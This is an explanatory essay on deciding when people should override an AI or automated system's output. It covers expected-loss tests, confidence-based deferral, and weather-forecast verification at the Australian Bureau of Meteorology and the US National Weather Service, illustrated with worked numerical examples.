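# Deciding case by case when humans should override an AI system

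## What an override rule has to decide

Many organisations run an AI system on a task that their own staff can also do. A hospital may have software that grades photographs of the retina and doctors who can grade them too. A social media company may have a classifier for harmful posts and moderators who can review the same posts. Usually neither the system nor the staff are better on every case. The hospital's software may be more accurate than its doctors overall but less accurate on one kind of image, and the hospital then gains if the doctors take over only those images. An override rule, in the broadest sense, is anything that determines which cases a person takes over.

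The default output is what the AI system would issue if nobody intervened. A person overrides the system by replacing or changing that output. A forecaster who lowers a predicted temperature by two degrees has overridden the system, and so has one who discards the whole forecast. A person who reads the default output and leaves it unchanged has not overridden the system, although reading it took time.

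### Who makes the choice

Somebody, or something, has to pick the cases, and there are three common arrangements.

With an intervention rule, an office decides in advance when staff should override the system. It first defines case types, which are groups based on, say, place or expected severity. It then goes through past results, sorts the cases into these types, and writes down in which types staff should override the system. The person on shift only has to check whether a case belongs to a type on the list, not judge whether the system is trustworthy that day. Weather offices have used such rules the longest.

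A deferral policy sends each case, as it arrives, either to the AI system or to a person. A model called the rejector makes this choice, and the person works only on the cases it passes along.

Under discretion, the person on the spot sees the default output and may override it whenever they choose. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, distinguishes this arrangement from the previous one with the example of a dermatologist checking for skin cancer. As an overseer, the dermatologist looks at the image and the machine's prediction and accepts or rejects the prediction. In the previous arrangement, an "orchestrator" assigns each image to the machine or to the dermatologist, and whichever one gets it decides alone.

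*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation, but it does not specify when they should. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the article's application from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

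### The test

The "when" has a fairly simple answer in principle. Override a case if

$$L_{\text{person}}(x) + c(x) < L_{\text{system}}(x)$$

where $x$ is the case, $L$ is the expected loss, and $c$ is the cost of the person's time. Expected loss means the probability of each possible mistake multiplied by how much that mistake costs, added up. If all mistakes cost the same, it is just the probability of being wrong, and it is convenient to measure the person's time in the same unit, as a fraction of one error.

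Both sides of the inequality are hard to estimate because nobody observes the expected loss on a single case. An office with an intervention rule uses average results for a case type, a deferral policy uses a model, and a person with discretion relies on an impression of how good they and the system are at that kind of case. The estimate for the person also has to reflect how they will actually work. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that someone who can see the algorithm's prediction may use it in their own answer, which changes their error rate in ways that are difficult to model beforehand. A doctor's accuracy on images alone may therefore not be the right estimate for a doctor who can also see the software's grade.

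Staff time deserves the same attention as the error rates. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, note that the loss on the human side may be above zero even when the human answers correctly, because asking a person uses resources. If the staff are few, their time should be valued by the good they could have done on another case in the same minutes, rather than by their hourly wage. Raghu and colleagues account for this by dividing the cases into a set for the algorithm alone and a set for people, sharing a fixed budget of human effort among the people's set, and looking for the division with the smallest total loss. When every case in the people's set gets the same amount of effort, the solution is to rank all the cases by the human's expected error minus the algorithm's. The algorithm takes the cases with the largest differences, and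 people take the rest.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system is right on 90% of cases and the person who could replace it is right on 85%. One group of cases, type A, makes up a fifth of the total. On type A the system is right 70% of the time and the person 90%. On everything else the system is right 95% of the time and the person 83.75%. In a batch of 1,000 cases the errors fall like this:

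| Cases | Number | System right | Person right | System's errors | Person's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 200 | 70% | 90% | 60 | 20 |
| All others | 800 | 95% | 83.75% | 40 | 130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 90% | 85% | 100 | 150 |

If the person overrides the system only on type A, the person makes 20 errors there and the system makes 40 on the other types. Together they make 60 errors, for 94% accuracy, which is better than either alone.

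Reviewing the 200 type A cases reduces errors by 40, or 0.20 per case. Review is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than a fifth of what it costs to correct an error. If correcting an error costs 50 euros, the person's time must cost less than 10 euros per case. On the other 800 cases, review isn't worthwhile even if the person works for free, because taking over would add about 0.11 errors per case.

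The figure of 0.20 assumes that the person opens only type A cases. If they have to look at all 1,000 cases to find the 200, avoiding the same 40 errors takes five times as many reviews. The gain falls to 0.04 errors per case, and reviewing is worthwhile only if preventing one error is worth the effort of more than 25 reviews. The actual threshold is somewhat less strict, because a glance takes less effort than a full review. Still, two arrangements with identical overrides can differ in whether they are worth running. An intervention rule or a deferral policy can spare the person most of the cases, whereas discretion requires someone to look at every case.

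### Why overall accuracy cannot settle it

A manager who saw only the bottom row of the table would compare 90% with 85% and never override the system. That would leave 40 avoidable errors in every thousand cases.

The manager also can't tell from the bottom row whether any such errors exist. A second person might also be right on 85% of cases, but with 65% on type A and 90% on the others. The system is better than this person on both groups, so overriding on type A would raise the errors from 100 to 110. The best rule for this person is never to override, which is the opposite of the rule for the first person despite the same overall score.

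Medical data show the same pattern. Raghu and colleagues studied photographs used to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the vessels of the retina. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5%, and full automation lowered it to 4%. When the algorithm graded only a fraction of the images and doctors graded the rest, the rate fell further, to roughly 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images, and its mistakes were concentrated in a small set where it did far worse than its average.

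Picking the right images accounts for only part of the last half point. Giving some images to the algorithm also let more doctors look at each of the others, and several opinions are usually better than one. The result was calculated from grades that doctors had already given, not from a trial in a working clinic. It is good evidence that an average can hide large differences between cases, but weaker evidence of how much a particular hospital would gain.

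Forecasters have made a similar complaint about their own scores. After a 2004 American Meteorological Society forum, Stuart, Market and colleagues reported general agreement that average errors in daily temperature forecasts probably hide what human forecasters contribute (*The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*). They also reported general agreement that offices should score important or difficult forecasts separately.

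Overall accuracy is just as misleading when a system's mistakes count for more than a person's, perhaps because they are harder to notice and correct. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the algorithm's loss by a weight. In the worked example, a weight of 2 makes the system's 100 errors count as 200, against the person's 150, so a rule based on the overall totals would give every case to the person. But on the 800 cases outside type A, the system's errors count as 80 and the person's as 130, so the system should keep those cases. The person should take them over only if the weight exceeds 3.25.

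### Why low confidence is not enough

Most classifiers produce a probability along with each answer, and one possible override rule is to call a person when that probability is low. *Classification with Reject Option*, a 2025 paper on error guarantees, traces this idea to C. K. Chow in 1957, when engineers were building machines to read printed characters. The paper also gives the rule now named after Chow, under which the machine refuses to answer whenever its highest class probability falls below a threshold.

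The threshold comes from the same comparison of losses. Let $p$ be the probability of the likeliest answer, and let every error have a loss of 1. Giving that answer then has an expected loss of $1 - p$, while refusing has a fixed loss $c$. So the machine should refuse when $1 - p \geq c$ or, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) puts it, when the highest probability is at most $1 - c$. If the loss from a refusal is a fifth of the loss from an error, the machine should answer only when it assigns its likeliest answer a probability above 80%. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), worked out the tradeoff between the error rate and the refusal rate, in which a stricter threshold means fewer errors and more refusals.

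This is optimal if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time, and if the loss from refusing is the same in every case. The second condition is reasonable for a machine that puts unreadable envelopes in a tray. It fails when the refused cases go to a person who makes more mistakes on some of them than on others.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma and has learned that it is very inaccurate on melanomas without pigment. By Chow's reasoning, it should pass these cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the system should issue the model's answer. Conversely, where the doctor is especially good, it can be right to hand over a case on which the model is fairly confident. Madras and colleagues prove that Chow-style rejection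 is the special case of deferral in which the person's loss is constant. The formal deferral rule that replaces it compares the model's loss with the person's on each case.

Both people in the worked example are wrong 15% of the time overall, so an engineer who ignores the time they spend might set the cost of refusing at 0.15. Assume that the system states a calibrated probability of 70% on every type A case and 95% on all the others. Chow's rule then hands over every case at or below 85%, which is exactly the type A cases. This removes 40 errors per thousand cases with the first person but adds 10 with the second. The system's confidence is the same in both situations because they differ only in the person.

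### The broken leg

Confidence can also mislead in the opposite direction, when the system is highly confident and wrong. The standard illustration comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who in the 1950s compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In his example, a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone sensible who then learned that the professor had just broken a leg would override the formula, however good its record.

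Meehl generally defended formulas, and his example is narrower than it may seem. Anyone can verify the fracture, and it almost certainly affects the outcome. Neither is true of a feeling that the professor seemed tired this morning.

The expected-loss test still handles the broken leg, provided that both sides of the comparison take account of what the person knows. The formula may be right on 95% of evenings overall, but it is right less often when the professor's leg is in plaster. A confidence threshold does not help, because the fracture is not among the formula's inputs and so its stated probability stays high. The methods that Ruggieri and Pugnana describe as novelty rejection make a system abstain on cases unlike its training data, such as patients younger than any in that data. They do not help either, because the inputs the formula does have for the professor are ordinary.

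The three arrangements handle exceptional facts differently. An office can write an intervention rule for the exceptions it foresees, such as an instruction to override whenever a particular sensor has failed. A rejector that works from the same inputs as the AI system cannot detect a fact missing from those inputs, though it may learn from past data that people do better than the system on the kinds of case where such facts tend to occur. Discretion lets a person act on a fact that nobody foresaw, but it also lets them act on a hunch.

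## Measuring where people improve on the system

An organisation can find out which of its people's hunches are worth acting on if it keeps a copy of the system's unedited output and later compares both versions with the outcome. Meteorologists call this comparison verification, and they have an advantage over most fields because they can check every forecast within days. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Australian Bureau of Meteorology does it. The Bureau started Jive as a research project in 2015 and made it an operational system in 2022. One purpose was to learn when its meteorologists improve on the automated forecast and when they should leave it alone.

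### What to record and compare

For every case, the record should include the unedited default output, the version the person issued, and the outcome. The default output is the easiest to lose because in many systems an edit overwrites it. At the Bureau, meteorologists adjust forecasts on a map grid in a program called the Graphical Forecast Editor. The same program produces AutoFcst, a parallel set of forecasts without human edits, and Jive stores both AutoFcst and the official public forecasts.

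Jive relies mostly on automatic weather stations for outcomes. The developers chose these over gridded maps of past weather because forecasters said they would trust station readings more. The maps had known faults, and the rainfall maps covered a different 24-hour period from the forecasts. The developers also left out stations that don't represent their surroundings, such as one on the edge of an exposed cliff.

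If the person can see the default output and leaves it alone, the two versions are identical and the difference is zero. That is the right figure for judging how the office works now, but it doesn't show how well the person would do if they had to decide the whole case themselves under a new rule. To estimate that, the office has to pick cases at random and ask people to answer them, hiding the default output if people wouldn't see it under the planned rule.

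Both versions must be scored on the same cases, so when one forecast is missing for a place and time, the Bureau drops the other. Suppose the automated feed fails on the ten stormiest days out of a hundred. Without matching, forecasters would be scored on all hundred days and the system only on the ninety easier ones, which would make the system look better than it should in the comparison.

The next step is to split the results by case type. The Bureau does this on its Evidence Targeted Automation web dashboards, where a manager or meteorologist can choose a region and see how competing forecasts scored for each number of days ahead. The split can reveal opposite faults that an average would hide. *Verification of probabilistic rainfall forecasts* (Jack, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Bureau's human forecasts predicted too little rain inland in winter, while the automated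 ones predicted too much in tropical and coastal regions. An office should define its case types before it looks at the results, using only facts that people know when they have to decide, which rules out a type such as "days that turned out hot".

Finally, each difference needs a confidence interval, calculated for the difference itself rather than for each score separately. A hard case usually makes both versions do worse, so much of that noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting such paired differences for language models and gives formulas for cases that come in clusters. Weather stations are clustered because those in the same heatwave are not independent tests, and the Bureau's intervals allow for this dependence between places.

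Splitting the results by case type makes false positives more likely. If an office tests twenty case types and people and the system are equally good on all of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can correct for this with Holm's method. With twenty comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The correction has to cover every comparison the office made, including those it thought were not interesting enough to report.

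### When the two sides answer different questions

For years the Bureau's hourly wind forecast had no clear definition. The automated version gave the median sustained wind at the hour, while meteorologists gave something closer to the peak sustained wind within the hour, which was more useful for wind warnings and some fire danger products. Scoring both against either quantity would have penalized one of them for forecasting something different.

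After the dashboards exposed the mismatch, the Bureau split the forecast into two numbers, the expected ten-minute mean wind at the hour and the expected peak within half an hour either side. Loveday and colleagues fitted a straight line to past observations to predict the peak from the mean, then applied it to forecasts for the spring of 2019. On every lead day, the converted forecasts predicted the hourly peak better than both the old automated forecast and the official one made by meteorologists.

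The same thing happened with fire danger. Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) report in *Using verification to inform the automation of fire danger forecasts* that meteorologists often raised the inputs to predict the day's maximum, while the automated forecast predicted the value on the hour. In *Using Evidence to Streamline Forecast Production*, Foley, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) attribute such conflicts to using one number for several purposes, and propose either redefining the service or adding another number. Jack and colleagues found a subtler case, in which forecasters were prepared to adjust the probability of rain to get the wording or icon they wanted on the public forecast. The adjusted probabilities would then score worse than the forecasters' actual beliefs.

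Even when a person and the system are forecasting the same quantity, they may be giving different summaries of it, such as the median and the mean. Suppose it stays dry on six days out of ten, and 10 mm of rain falls on each of the other four. The median is 0 mm and the mean is 4 mm. A forecast of 4 every day has a mean squared error of 24, against 40 for a forecast of 0. But the forecast of 0 has the lower mean absolute error, at 4 against 4.8. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, therefore argues that forecasters should know in advance either which score will apply or which summary to give. In other fields, the equivalent is to write down the question and check that the system's training target and the staff's instructions both match it.

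### Extreme cases

During Australia's "Black Summer" of 2019–20, official and automated forecasts of maximum temperature had similar mean squared errors. Forecasters still believed they were improving on the automated system in extreme heat.

Scoring forecasts only on the days that turned out extremely hot leaves out every false alarm. Someone who forecasts 42°C every day of the year would score very well. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

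Other ways of selecting cases have similar flaws. Taggart imagines an agency with an automated system A and a more expensive system B, whose team sees A's forecast before issuing its own. The agency will close B unless it does better than A on rainfall of at least 20 mm an hour. If the agency scores the hours when either forecast reached 20 mm, B's team can get an hour included by forecasting exactly 20 whenever it expects that number to beat A's. If the agency selects hours by A's forecast alone, B's team gains nothing by exaggerating, but A's team can avoid the comparison by keeping every forecast just under 20. An office whose developers aren't manipulating forecasts in this way can reasonably select cases by the system's default output, but it will miss the extremes that the system failed to predict, where people may help most.

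Taggart's alternative keeps every case in the comparison but counts only the part of each error that lies above a threshold. Consider someone who will open a cooling centre if the forecast exceeds some temperature $\theta$. The forecast leads to the wrong choice only when $\theta$ lies between the forecast and the outcome. Take the cost of that wrong choice to be the distance between $\theta$ and the outcome. Adding up this cost over every possible $\theta$ and doubling it gives the ordinary squared error. Threshold-weighted squared error is the same sum taken only over values of $\theta$ above a threshold $t$. For a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$ it works out as

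$$
S_t(x,y)=\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if neither is above } t\\
(x-y)^2 & \text{if both are above } t\\
(y-t)^2 & \text{if only the outcome is above } t \text{ (a miss)}\\
(x-y)^2-(t-y)^2 & \text{if only the forecast is above } t \text{ (a false alarm)}
\end{cases}
$$

Here are four invented days with a threshold of 40°C:

| Observed | Default output | Forecaster | Squared error, default | Squared error, forecaster | Threshold-weighted, default | Threshold-weighted, forecaster |
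|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 39 | 42 | 16 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 38 | 39 | 41 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 27 | 28 | 29 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 24 | 26 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 18 | 18 | 9 | 6 |

The forecaster and the system tie on ordinary squared error. Scoring only the day that exceeded 40°C makes the forecaster look sixteen times better. The threshold-weighted totals are 6 for the forecaster and 9 for the system, a much smaller advantage, because the forecaster's false alarm on the second day now counts. Someone who forecast 42 on all four days would match the forecaster on the hot day but finish with a threshold-weighted total of 137. More generally, forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than the mean they actually expect.

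The Bureau set the threshold at each station's 97th percentile and found that its forecasters had been right about extreme heat. Their improvement on the system was statistically significant for forecasts one to three days ahead.

The method weights errors in one direction more heavily than in the other, and an office might weight them differently. A forecast two degrees above the threshold with an outcome two degrees below it scores 12, while the reverse error scores 4. This three-to-one ratio comes from the algebra, regardless of the errors' consequences.

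Scoring only the extremes that occurred can also change which forecaster comes first. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a physics-based weather model with three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model generally came first when only the records that occurred were scored, but at longer ranges it did considerably worse than all three AI models on threshold-weighted error. For heat, it missed 47% of the records, and 65% of the records it forecast never happened. The AI model Aurora missed 73%, but only 29% of the records it forecast were false alarms. Which model is better depends on how much harm a missed heatwave does compared with a needless warning, and an office should settle that before choosing a score. Where answers are yes or no, as in screening, the office can count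 misses and false alarms separately and multiply each count by the harm that one such error does.

### Later information

If the system produces its forecast at four in the morning and a meteorologist edits it at ten, the meteorologist has six more hours of observations. A better score for the edited forecast then reflects both the meteorologist's skill and the newer data. To separate the two, the office can record the time of both versions and, where possible, run the system again at ten. Suppose the mean squared error is 9 for the system's four o'clock forecast, 7 for its ten o'clock forecast and 6 for the meteorologist's version. Two thirds of the apparent human improvement then came from newer data, and the office could get that part by rerunning the system without the meteorologist.

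Some of what a person learns later can't be included in a second run. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that people may use "intangibles" that nobody records. Examples include a phone call from a fire crew and Meehl's broken leg. These are real advantages and belong in the person's score. A one-line reason for each override lets reviewers see later which advantages came from facts the system could have had.

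Running a system on old cases can also give it an unfair advantage. Biegert and colleagues note that reconstructions of past weather may contain information that was unavailable when the original forecasts were made. A retrospective run should use only inputs that were available at the time and cases not in the system's training data.

### Outcomes nobody sees

A weather forecast can be checked whatever it predicted, but in many other jobs the decision itself determines whether anyone learns the right answer. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. D'Amour ran into it while advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved an applicant whom the AI system would have refused, repayment data showed who was right. When the officer refused someone the system would have approved, there was no loan and therefore no repayment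 data. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists hiring, medical testing and content moderation among the other fields where the problem occurs.

So many outcomes can be missing that we can't tell whether people improve on the system. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where an algorithm recommends either cash bail or release without payment. In 943 hearings the judge didn't see the recommendation, and in 284 of them the judge's decision differed from it. In 195 of these the judge released the person without payment, so the researchers could check what the person did after release. In the other 89 the judge imposed cash bail, and nobody can know how those people would have behaved without it. Because the judge could have been right about all 89 or wrong about all 89,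 the difference between the judge's error rate and the algorithm's could be anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide.

A randomised trial removes part of this uncertainty. Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw the recommendation, so both groups of hearings should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released without payment. If the judge releases three more such people per hundred in one group than in the other, three fewer must be among those given cash bail there. Researchers can therefore use the visible errors to calculate the difference in invisible errors between the groups, but not the total in either group. The trial found that the recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The algorithm never decided a case on its own, so the same data give only a range for its accuracy.

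An organisation could adapt this to overrides by letting the default output stand in a random sample of the cases that a person wanted to change, if mistakes in those cases would be tolerable. A lender could do this with very small loans, but a hospital usually can't and has to look for another outcome that it can observe for every patient.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on heart tracings to predict which patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. The answer was known only for patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. The researchers measured the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among tested patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. For untested patients, the researchers used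 serious cardiac events within 30 days as a substitute outcome, and the scores fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing.

This happens because doctors usually test a patient with a normal-looking tracing only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. A normal tracing can therefore be associated with disease among tested patients, and a model may learn that link even though it doesn't hold for everyone else. A hospital that scored these models only on tested patients could assign the models the very cases it should leave to doctors. The substitute outcome is imperfect too, since some missed heart disease causes no event within a month and some events have other causes.

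Expert opinion is a weaker fallback for cases with no known outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers predictions of neurological recovery, where some patients' outcomes are unknown because of their treatment. It uses standard scores for patients with a known outcome and experts' estimates of what would have happened for the rest. Reporting results for the two groups separately seems wise, especially when the experts belong to the profession being compared with the system.

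### What happens when people see their results

In the dry season of 2016, meteorologists in Australia's Northern Territory edited automated temperature forecasts and made them less accurate. They didn't know this because they had no verification results. Once they had the results, they and their managers agreed to leave the automated temperatures mostly alone. Loveday and colleagues report that in the following seasons, short-range forecasts improved by more than one lead day, meaning that a forecast for two days ahead was at least as accurate as the old one for the next day.

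Showing people their results may also improve their work. Jack and colleagues noticed a jump in the skill of some forecast offices relative to the automated rainfall forecast. They suggested, but didn't establish, that the forecasters improved because they had seen how their earlier forecasts compared with what happened. If they are right, an office that compares people with a system using data from before anyone had feedback will underestimate its people, and may automate work that they would soon have done better than the system.

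Forecasters may have a lot to learn from such results. *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 50 forecasters named personal experience on shift as their most important source of knowledge about model quality. They placed themselves on the confident side of the scale in 81% of their written comments on model quality. They also asked for verification by situation, such as results from similar past cases, which an overall score doesn't provide.

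The practical remedy is to record the date people first saw their results and analyse the periods before and after separately. An office should share the results, give people a season or so to adjust, and measure again before deciding what to automate. If several offices are involved, some can see their results earlier than others. An improvement only in the offices with feedback is much better evidence that the feedback helped than an improvement everywhere, which could come from easier weather or a change in the system.

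### How many cases it takes

Give each case a value of 1 if only the person is right, −1 if only the system is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The average of these values is the gap in accuracy. If the person is right with probability $p_h$ and the system with probability $p_s$, and their errors are independent, the number of paired cases needed is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_h(1-p_h) + p_s(1-p_s)\right]}{(p_h - p_s)^2}$$

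The bracketed term is the variance of the value for a single case. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

On type A in the earlier worked example, the person was right on 90% of cases and the system on 70%. The bracket is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30 and the squared gap is 0.04, so $n$ = 7.84 × 0.30 / 0.04, or about 60 cases. If the accuracies were 92% and 90%, the bracket would be 0.0736 + 0.09 = 0.1636 and the squared gap 0.0004, so $n$ would be about 3,200. The gap is a tenth as large, which alone would require a hundred times as many cases, but the lower variance reduces that to about 55 times as many.

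| Person right | System right | Paired cases needed | Cases to go through if the type is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 60 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 80% | 200 | 20,000 |
| 90% | 85% | 680 | 68,000 |
| 92% | 90% | 3,200 | 320,000 |

Errors by the person and the system are rarely independent. If both tend to fail on the same hard cases, they disagree less often and the gap is easier to detect. In the last row, independence implies that exactly one of them is right on 16.4% of cases. If that happened on only 6%, about 1,170 cases would be enough. Clustering increases the number of cases needed. With ten weather stations per day and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the number of readings needed rises from 3,200 to 17,600.

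Two further adjustments increase the number of cases needed to support an override rule. If the person's time is worth 5 percentage points of accuracy, the 20-point gap on type A leaves 15 points to detect, which takes about 105 cases. If type A is one of twenty types being tested, the strictest step of Holm's method raises the original 60 cases to about 112.

Differences between people and the system are hard to measure on rare case types. A clinic that sees 50 patients a day needs more than three years to collect 60 cases of a type that makes up one in a thousand, and by then an upgrade to the system may have made the results obsolete. The clinic can collect cases faster by pooling data with other clinics or by having both people and the system answer rare cases from an archive. It can also merge similar types, at the risk that averaging them hides the difference it was looking for. Most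 organisations will still be unable to detect small differences on rare types, so they should look only for large ones there.

Finding no significant difference in a small sample is also only weak evidence that people add nothing. With 20 cases of type A, the test would miss the true 20-point gap more than 60% of the time.

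## Writing intervention rules from past results

For verification results to change forecasts, an office has to tell its staff how to act on them. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology did this in national operating procedures introduced in stages in mid-2018 and mid-2019. For forecasts three to seven days ahead, forecasters had to start from an automated first draft and could change it only where it had a known deficiency and the weather would significantly affect the community. Whenever they intervened, they recorded the time and their reason so that the Bureau could improve both the procedures and the draft.

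### How the Australian procedure came about

*Streamlining the graphical forecast process* (Just and Foley, 2020) describes how the draft began in the New South Wales office, where managers were worried about the work of editing seven days of forecast maps. A study there compared forecasters' maps for days 5 to 7 with maps a standard process would have produced, and found that following the process caused no obvious loss of quality. In 2012 local meteorologists turned the process into a program called FirstCutForecast. After that, the office's forecasters edited days 5 to 7 only if they had a strong reason based on community impact.

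Other offices hardly used the program. Their managers didn't back it, and early versions couldn't forecast thunderstorms, drizzle, fog or frost. Forecasters also distrusted the blend of weather models behind it, and feared that a draft rebuilt each time a forecast was issued would flip back and forth.

The Bureau tested these worries through systematic verification, which began in 2015 and found that the draft was generally about as good as the official forecast. A "flip-flop index" showed that forecasts based on the blend were often steadier than the official ones. Meanwhile, developers added the missing weather types. By the end of 2019, forecasters across the seven regional offices were running FirstCutForecast about as often as those in New South Wales. That is only a rough sign of compliance, because the Bureau counted how often people ran the program, not how many days of the forecast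 they filled with it.

"About as good" may sound like a weak reason to stop editing, but it is enough once the office counts forecasters' time.

### Deciding whether an edit is worth making

Forecasters still need a way to tell which weather matters enough. Sturrock and Griffiths (2020), in *The changing role of operational meteorologists*, describe the matrix that the Bureau gave them. One side rates how confident the forecaster is in the expected event, and the other rates how much changing the forecast would help community safety and prosperity. Together the ratings lead to one of three answers:

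| Answer | Expected effect of the edit on the forecast or warning service |
|---|---|
| No intervention | None |
| Intervention recommended | Demonstrable |
| Intervention required | Critical |

For an event six days away that the forecaster rates "Unlikely", the matrix recommends an edit only if its value is "Extremely High". A possible tropical cyclone would qualify. Three days ahead, if the general situation is fairly certain, the matrix may recommend marking where severe thunderstorms are likely or adding detail about a significant wind change. The Bureau left edits for today, tomorrow and the day after to forecasters' judgement rather than the matrix.

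Sturrock and Griffiths illustrate the matrix with a case from October 2019. Fires were burning in northeast New South Wales and southeast Queensland after three very dry, warm years. On 8 October, weather models suggested 10 to 20 mm of rain over the fire areas on the 11th and 12th. Widespread rain would have dampened the fires, but forecasters concluded that the rain would come from thunderstorms. Some places might get less than 1 mm and others well over 20 mm. Gusts could drive the fires erratically, and lightning could start new ones.

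The forecasters mostly accepted the draft's chance of rain but changed the thunderstorm forecast. They rated the event "Likely" and the value of the edit "High to Very High", so the matrix supported the edit. If the same storms had been heading for an area without fire or drought, the forecasters would have rated the value "Low to Moderate" and left the draft alone. Widespread thunderstorms followed, bringing around 10 mm of rain to many places and up to 50 mm to a few.

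The edit looks well justified, but we can't tell how often such edits succeed from one successful case chosen to explain a procedure. The example does show that a forecast can need editing even when its numbers are acceptable. The draft's rain probabilities were reasonable, but a fire agency could have read them as assurance that relief was coming.

The case also shows that the procedure still depends heavily on judgement. The forecaster on shift gives both ratings, and neither takes into account whether forecasters have done better than the draft on similar events. A forecaster who is confident, mistaken and worried about the public could get a "recommended" from the matrix every time. Only the requirement for a known deficiency ties the edit to past results, so an office that copies the matrix should copy that requirement too.

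### The route taken in the US Central Region

The US National Weather Service arrived at a similar arrangement, but its forecasters had more say in it. Local offices had used the same map-editing program as the Bureau since the early 2000s, each with its own tools and habits. When the service joined their maps, the forecasts often didn't match at the boundaries. In 2008 the Central Region, which has 38 forecast offices, formed a team of managers and union members to deal with the problem. Forecasters made up 80% of the original team, according to its slides, *ForecastBuilder Experiment in Central Region*.

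One of the team's eight recommendations was to retire the existing policy for days 4 to 7, because many offices weren't following it. The region then needed a common draft good enough to leave unchanged most of the time. Wolyn (2014), in *Verification of Forecast Grids in the Central Region*, compared individual weather models, statistical guidance and blends across all 38 offices. A blend of everything had the smallest mean absolute error overall. In mountainous areas, the best draft was a version of that blend corrected at each grid point for its average error over the previous 30 days. The correction helped most with temperature and did little for dew point.

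The team followed the same steps for each change. It planned the concept, got approval from a council of managers and union representatives, and tested the change in groups of offices. It then revised the change in response to feedback and got the council's approval again before introducing it across the region. Just and Foley say that the team always replied to forecasters' comments, and that the success of the day 4 to 7 process made other offices more willing to accept later changes.

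The region then tested a program called ForecastBuilder from October 2016 to March 2017. Titus (2018) reports in *Improving Forecast Consistency, Accuracy, and Efficiency* that every office used the same blend as its starting point for days 2 to 7, and ten offices had to use the full program. Forecasters could edit "foundation" maps such as temperature, wind and precipitation, which the program used to calculate snow and ice accumulation. A forecaster who disliked the snow map was supposed to change the maps it came from, so that the forecast stayed internally consistent.

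The team told forecasters to look for "targets of opportunity", places where an edit would be especially worthwhile. *Use of National Blend of Models for Forecast Consistency* (Wolyn, 2020) describes the aim as adjusting the common draft where this would significantly change the forecast's message. This leaves more to each forecaster's judgment than the Australian matrix does.

Just, Wiedenfeld and Greif (2018), in *Producing a Consistent, Scientific, and Structurally Sound Forecast*, report that the experiment made forecasts more consistent between offices, noticeably improved verification scores and saved time. The consistency result is the most convincing, since offices that share a starting point should produce more similar forecasts. The improvement in scores is harder to interpret because no office in the region still worked from its own starting point for comparison, so a winter that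 was easier to forecast could account for some of the gain.

The two routes had different drawbacks. Australian managers achieved nationwide adoption sooner, but Just and Foley say forecasters had contributed less and were less engaged with the changes. The Central Region earned more trust but covered only part of the country. Just, Wiedenfeld and Greif (2020) report in *A 10-Year History of Improving Gridded Forecasting in the National Weather Service* that the region moved to a national blend in 2019.

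Manikin and Rudack (2026), in *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*, say that the blend now serves as the forecast for days 4 to 7 in the contiguous United States. The national Weather Prediction Center makes only minor edits, in consultation with local offices. Local offices still edit the forecast for days 0 to 3, but the National Weather Service intends to pursue a national process for those days too.

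### Forecasters' objections

Forecasters in both countries objected, and the evidence supports some of their objections. The most serious was that a blend averages out extremes. Just and Foley report that forecasters would grant that the blend does well over the long run but ask about the "events that really mean something". Just and Foley answer that the blend will show a high-impact event if the models agree on it.

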